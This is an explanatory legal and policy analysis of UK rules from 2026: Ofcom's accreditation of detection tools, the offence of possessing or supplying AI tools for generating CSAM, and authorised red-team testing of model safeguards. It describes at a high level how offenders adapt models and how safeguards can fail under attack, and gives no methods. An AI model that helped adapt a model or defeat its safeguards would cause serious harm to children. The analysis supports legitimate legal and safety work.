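The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (May 2026) describe an audit and set no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate. The developer answers questions about the tool, and an assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or 0 if the evidence is inadequate or appears misleading. The tool needs 80% of the available points for its performance metrics and at least 40% for each of the other objectives, which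 include the quality of its training and test data and its resistance to attack.

If there are four questions about performance metrics, a developer who gets 5 points on three and 1 on the fourth scores 16 out of 20, which is exactly 80%. On an objective with the lower pass mark of 40%, one answer worth 5 points and three worth 1 would be enough, for a total of 8 out of 20. The objectives fall into four groups, and the tool must also score at least 60% in each group, so a developer could not pass with weak answers everywhere else. The draft's overall pass mark of 60% has no effect, because a weighted average of four scores of at least 60% cannot be lower than 60%.

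The developer must measure the false-positive rate and show that the tool can detect illegal content and suits its intended services. But the points are for the quality of the evidence, so a tool with a thoroughly documented false-positive rate of 0.1% could in principle pass, even though about 99% of its flags would be wrong on the service in the first row of the table. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing, so the assessor would also rely heavily on the developer's own tests.

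When Martin wrote on 16 November, Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools. Until it accredits one, it cannot order a provider to use a specific technology. For child sexual abuse content, the Act also lets Ofcom order a provider to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find technology that meets the standards. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* lists prior accreditation as a condition only for notices that require a specific technology. Since the standards and Ofcom's guidance on notices are now in place, Ofcom may already be able to issue a best-endeavours notice to an encrypted messaging service.

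## The offence aimed at image generators and the law on testing AI models

Ofcom's codes and notices concern existing images, but section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets the software that produces them. It creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool built for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Act also lets ministers authorise AI developers and charities to test whether ordinary AI models can produce CSAM.

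### The gap in the earlier law

AI-generated CSAM was already illegal, but the law on indecent images did not cover AI models, because a model is a file of numbers, not an image. The Home Office's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who adapt ordinary AI models to produce CSAM better and then sell them to other offenders at a large profit. Police who found such a model on a suspect's computer, but no images, could not charge the suspect simply for having it. To convict a seller, prosecutors would have needed a more general law, such as the one against assisting another person's crime.

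The IWF found one anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of past abuse. Removing one such model from circulation could prevent more images than adding thousands of hashes to a database would, if no other copies survive.

### What section 72 prohibits

Section 72 applies to England and Wales, and sections 73 and 74 create nearly identical offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A person commits the offence by making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating CSAM or "facilitating" its creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The Act's term for such a thing is a "CSA image-generator". A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover an online tool that customers never download.

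In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence covers tools for making realistic images and the non-photographic "prohibited images" that the IWF keeps on a separate list. The Scottish offence covers only tools for making photographs or images that look like photographs, so it doesn't cover a tool for making illegal cartoons.

The definition of the offence does not include the words "knowingly" or "intentionally". For making or adapting a tool, the words "for use" partly serve the same purpose, because prosecutors have to show what the tool was for. For possession, they have to show that the defendant had the tool and that somebody had made or adapted it for creating CSAM. A defendant who proves that they did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect it then has a defence. This defence might succeed for somebody who bought a second-hand laptop with such a model on it, but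 it would fail for somebody who had good reason to be suspicious and chose not to look.

A separate defence covers people who received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom's staff and those who assist them with online safety work, and people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Academics and journalists have no general defence of having a legitimate reason. A researcher who studies these models could argue that the work helps prevent crime, but would have to prove it in court.

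According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, the offence applies to companies as well as individuals. If a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

Internet services have some protection. A network that merely carries the data commits no offence. Neither does a website that stores a model for a user, as long as the website did not know what the model was at upload and removes it promptly after finding out. A site where people share AI models therefore doesn't have to search for illegal ones to stay within section 72. The storage protection covers only what users provide, so a company cannot rely on it for its own models.

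The offence also applies to UK nationals and UK companies abroad. A foreign developer who publishes an adapted model from another country is much harder to prosecute, even if British offenders download it. Police can still charge people who possess the model in the UK, but it remains available for others to download.

### Guides to making the images

Since 2015 it has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. The definition left out advice on making pseudo-photographs, which include realistic AI images. In 2023 the IWF found offenders sharing guides to making CSAM with AI, and possessing these guides was not an offence under that law.

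Section 75 closes this gap by extending the offence to advice on creating CSAM of any kind, including prohibited images. Section 76 creates an equivalent offence in Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years. A person charged in Scotland has a defence if they prove a legitimate reason for having the manual, so the Scottish manual offence is less strict for researchers than the offence of possessing a generator.

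### Is section 72 in force?

Section 72 was not in force in late August 2026, and there is no good evidence that it has started since. Only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June, although *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, published by the law firm Kingsley Napley on 28 May 2026, said that the Act would take effect that day.

Section 255 of the Act sets out when its provisions start. Some started on 29 April, the day the Act became law, and others started automatically two months later. Section 72 is in neither group, so it starts only when the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State makes regulations to start it. The first such regulations took effect on 29 June, but days later DWF, another law firm, warned police forces in its guide *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the Act was "not fully in force". In late August the government's legislation website still marked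 sections 72 to 76 as "prospective", although it had recorded the June regulations for other sections.

The evidence from November is weaker. The Act's contents page on the legislation website, current to 6 November, lists only one change the editors had yet to add, and it concerns a different section. *MOJ circular* (Powell, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice had announced the start of four sections, none of which is section 72. But the image generator offence is a Home Office policy, so its absence from another ministry's notice doesn't prove much.

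Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice choose when their own versions of the offence start, so possessing a model could become illegal in England before it does in Scotland. The offence should not apply to somebody who deleted a model before it started, but anyone who still has one will need a defence.

Section 84, which took effect immediately, lets border officers scan a traveller's device if they reasonably suspect it contains CSAM. According to the Home Office factsheet, the scan takes about 15 seconds and detects only material already in the police's Child Abuse Image Database. Nothing in the factsheet suggests that the scan can recognise an image generator.

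### Which AI models the offence covers

The offence most clearly covers a model adapted specifically to produce CSAM. Both the person who adapted it and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy would commit the offence, even if police never found an image. The word "facilitating" should also cover an add-on that cannot produce images by itself. Proving the purpose will be easy if the seller advertised it. It could be harder for a model adapted to reproduce a particular child's likeness, because the model could have an innocent use and prosecutors would need other evidence of its purpose.

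Anyone can download, run and alter a general-purpose open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. Offenders can misuse such a model, but that does not mean the developer made it for creating CSAM. Responding to developers' concerns, the Home Office says in a factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who adapt models specifically for abuse. The factsheet doesn't bind a court, but the wording of section 72 supports this reading. If an offender adapts a lawful model to create CSAM, the adapted copy is illegal but the original stays lawful.

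This protects open research, but it also means that a developer can publish a model knowing that some people will probably adapt it for abuse and still commit no offence under section 72. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall their copies or force them to install a safer version. Under the offence, the police have to pursue each person who adapts or possesses an illegal copy.

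Commercial services with weak safeguards are the hardest case. A useful comparison with section 72 here is section 99 of the Act, which deals with "nudification" tools and other generators of fake intimate images. Section 99's definition of those images comes from an offence that concerns pictures of adults.

| | Section 72: CSAM | Section 99: fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Simple possession is an offence | Yes | No |
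| How to judge a tool's purpose | No test in the Act | What a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No | Yes |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Under section 99, a company that makes what a reasonable person would regard as a nudification tool has to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent, so weak safeguards could lead directly to a conviction. Under section 72, which covers tools for making CSAM, weak safeguards are at most evidence of what the tool was for. Carelessness alone would not be enough for a conviction, though a company that deliberately removed a safeguard to attract people who wanted CSAM would be at much greater risk of one. Section 72 has the higher maximum sentence, but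 in this respect it requires less of a general-purpose service than the law on fake images of adults.

Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X under the Online Safety Act in January 2026, after people used X's AI chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs into sexualised images. Section 72 was not yet law, and in any case it creates a criminal offence, which is for prosecutors to take to court. Ofcom has to show that X failed in its duties as a platform, but not that anyone designed Grok to produce illegal images.

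That is an easier case to make, but the duties concern content that users can come across on the service, so they fit an image that Grok posts publicly on X much better than one that somebody generates with a separate tool and never shares. If the unshared image were CSAM, making it would still be a crime, but the user would be the one committing it.

Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the controversy also prompted the government to bring a third law into force, which makes it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image without consent. Parliament had passed that law the previous summer, and campaigners had complained about the delay. Section 72 could be delayed just as long, since the Act sets no deadline for bringing it into force.

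### Testing models before offenders misuse them

An offence aimed at purpose-built tools does little to make ordinary models safer. Developers of those models need to know whether their safeguards work, but the law put testers at risk of prosecution when a test revealed a failure. If a model produced an illegal image during a test, the tester might have committed a crime by creating it, and the company might have committed another by keeping it as evidence of the fault.

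On 12 November 2025 the government announced an amendment to deal with this. It would let the Technology Secretary and Home Secretary designate AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the IWF, as authorised testers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The testers could check a model's safeguards against producing CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

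The final Act includes a "technology testing defence". According to the Home Office factsheet, ministers can also use it to let organisations possess purpose-built CSAM generators, for example to study what they can do. Section 72 would otherwise make it risky for a charity to keep one for research. Parliament left ministers to decide which organisations may do so, so the defence does not automatically protect every developer or academic who wants to run a test.

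Authorised testing has risks, since a successful attack on a model's safeguards creates illegal material. The government promised that a group of experts would design rules for protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting the researchers who see the images. The need for such precautions is a good reason to limit the number of testers, but a small developer without the staff or secure systems to qualify might need to rely on an outside body such as the IWF.

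Both official descriptions present testing as permitted, and neither mentions a duty to test. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, said the measure would ensure that child safety was "designed into AI systems, not bolted on as an afterthought". Careful companies can now test without fear of prosecution, but permission alone cannot ensure that safety is designed in, because a company that doesn't want to know about its model's faults can choose not to apply.

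The IWF welcomed the power but wants safety by design to be compulsory. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said in the government's press release that safety "needs to be baked into new technology" and that the announcement "could be" a vital step. The case for compulsion is strong for large commercial services, because the companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to volunteer. Section 72 gives them little extra incentive, as it has no defence for developers who took reasonable steps.

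Compulsory testing would be harder to apply to open-weight models. A model might pass every test at release and fail after a user alters it. The law could require the developer to test how easily people can remove the safeguards, but the developer could not guarantee how every later copy would behave. A British duty would also be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the UK, whereas a company that sells a service to British customers could lose those sales. Even when testing is voluntary, a British authorisation doesn't protect a company from prosecution for tests it runs in another country.

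Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, went further than Kendall and said the measure would mean that legitimate AI tools "cannot be manipulated" into producing such material. No realistic amount of testing can establish that. If a model's safeguard fails once in every 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. A million similar attempts by users would produce about 100 illegal images. Offenders may also find methods that the testers did not try. Testing is still worthwhile because it can find the more common failures before release. But a developer has to fix what the tests find and keep testing as the model and its users change.
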